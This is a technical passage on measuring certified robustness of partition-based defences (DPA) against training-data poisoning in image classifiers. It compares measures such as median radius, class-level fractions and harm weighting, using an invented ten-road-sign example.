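Partitioning may do the most harm on rare kinds of input. Suppose 100 training images show road signs at night. With 50 partitions, about 13% of the base classifiers will train on none of them. With 250 partitions, about 67% will train on none, and the vote on a night-time sign is likely to be close unless those classifiers can generalize from daytime images. Levine and Feizi found weak evidence of this on German traffic signs. Evening out the contrast of the images raised accuracy by 2.64 points with 50 partitions and helped much more with 100.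 They suggest that smaller partitions are more likely to lack examples of some classes in some lighting conditions.

### Ten road signs

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Two defences, P and Q, classify the same ten photographs of road signs, and the poison budget is five. The harm column lists how harmful a mistake on each photograph would be, with 1 the least harmful. "Wrong" means the defence misclassifies the photograph even without poisoning.

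| Photograph | Class | Harm | Radius under P | Radius under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parking | 1 | 20 | 6 |
| 2 | Parking | 1 | 18 | 5 |
| 3 | Parking | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | Parking | 1 | 12 | Wrong |
| 5 | Yield | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| 6 | Yield | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | Yield | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | Stop | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | Stop | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | Stop | 5 | Wrong | 4 |

Each defence classifies nine photographs correctly and certifies six of them at a budget of five. Suppose the operator has also named photographs 8 and 9 as critical because they show signs outside a school.

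| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Certified fraction at 2 poisons | 90% | 90% |
| Certified fraction at 5 poisons | 60% | 60% |
| Certified fraction at 8 poisons | 60% | 20% |
| Median radius | 11 | 6 |
| Lowest certified fraction of any class, at 5 poisons | 0% | 50% |
| Harm-weighted certified fraction, at 5 poisons | 32% | 64% |
| Smallest radius on the critical list | 2 | 7 |
| Correct, certified and guaranteed an answer, at 5 poisons | 50% | 0% |

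The full curves are identical up to five poisons, and P is ahead at every budget from six to 20, so a researcher who looked only at the curves would choose P. An operator worried about sabotage at junctions should prefer Q, because P certifies no stop signs at five poisons. The choice is harder if the system abstains whenever it can't certify its answer. An attacker with five poisons might then be able to make Q abstain on any photograph, while P is sure to answer correctly on five photographs, none of them stop signs.

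Neither defence rules out success for an attacker who only needs a mistake on any one stop sign. P misclassifies photograph 10 even without poison, and Q's certified radius there is 4, one less than needed.

### What the measures cost and how they mislead

Every measure in the example starts from the same list of radii, and for DPA, training takes nearly all the time needed to produce that list. On one graphics processor, Levine and Feizi needed about 1.5 minutes for each of 50 CIFAR-10 partitions, or 75 minutes in total, and about five hours in total for 1,000 partitions. Counting votes and sorting the radii adds little, so computing the full curve takes hardly longer than computing a single point on it. Worst-case accuracy is much harder to compute, because the exact calculation is NP-hard.

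The median radius is the largest number of poisons at which at least half the test inputs are still correctly classified and certified. It reduces the certified accuracy curve to one number, but doesn't describe the other half of the inputs. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report a median radius of 9 for 50 partitions and 5 for 250, even though the 250-partition ensemble certifies far more images against 20 poisons.

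For very accurate ensembles, the median certified radius can depend almost entirely on the number of partitions. In Levine and Feizi's tests of label flipping on traffic signs, ensembles with 50, 100 and 200 partitions had medians of 25, 50 and 99, each at or next to the highest possible radius. The headline result for EnsembleCert is also a median, so it doesn't show how the weakest inputs fared.

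Comparing medians across datasets also requires accounting for class size. DPA's median is 20 poisons on traffic signs and 9 on CIFAR-10, but a traffic sign class has about 900 training images on average, compared with 5,000 for a CIFAR-10 class. The medians are therefore about 2.2% and 0.18% of one class, so the difference in protection is larger relative to class size than in raw counts.

The lowest class-level fraction requires only the test labels, which researchers already have, and it exposes a constant classifier, which scores zero. However, it is noisy. If a test set has 43 classes with 100 images each, and the true certified fraction is 60% for every class, the lowest measured fraction will typically be around 49% by chance alone. A defender should therefore report the number of images in each class and check a low result on new data. Classes may also be the wrong groups to compare,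 since a high score for stop signs in general can hide a low score for stop signs at night.

Setting the weights is the only difficult part of calculating a harm-weighted fraction, and a developer who sets them after seeing the radii can make a favourite defence look better. It helps to check how much the ranking depends on the exact weights. In the example, Q beats P whenever a stop sign has a weight above 1, so people who disagree about whether that weight should be 3 or 10 can still agree on the defence.

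The smallest radius over a list of critical inputs comes closest to what an attacker who chooses the target looks for, but it depends heavily on the list. Adding photograph 10 would reduce Q's result from 7 to 4, and P would fail. A long list will almost always include an input with a tiny radius, so the minimum won't separate good defences from bad ones. The number of uncertified inputs on the list is then more useful. The list may also be out of date by the time of an attack, because a new photograph of the same sign is a new input with its own radius.

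The share of inputs that are both certified and guaranteed an answer matters only if the system withholds uncertified answers. If the system always answers, this share makes the defence look worse than it is. For DPA, the share is the certified fraction at twice the budget.

Any weakness in the proof affects all these measures. DPA may certify a smaller fraction of cats than of ships even if cats are no easier to attack, and a tighter certificate might narrow the gap.

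Researchers could publish the true label, the prediction and the radius for every test input. Readers could then choose their own measure, whether the curve, the median, the class-level fractions or a version with their own weights. An operator would still have to run the ensemble on their own critical inputs, because no public test set contains them.
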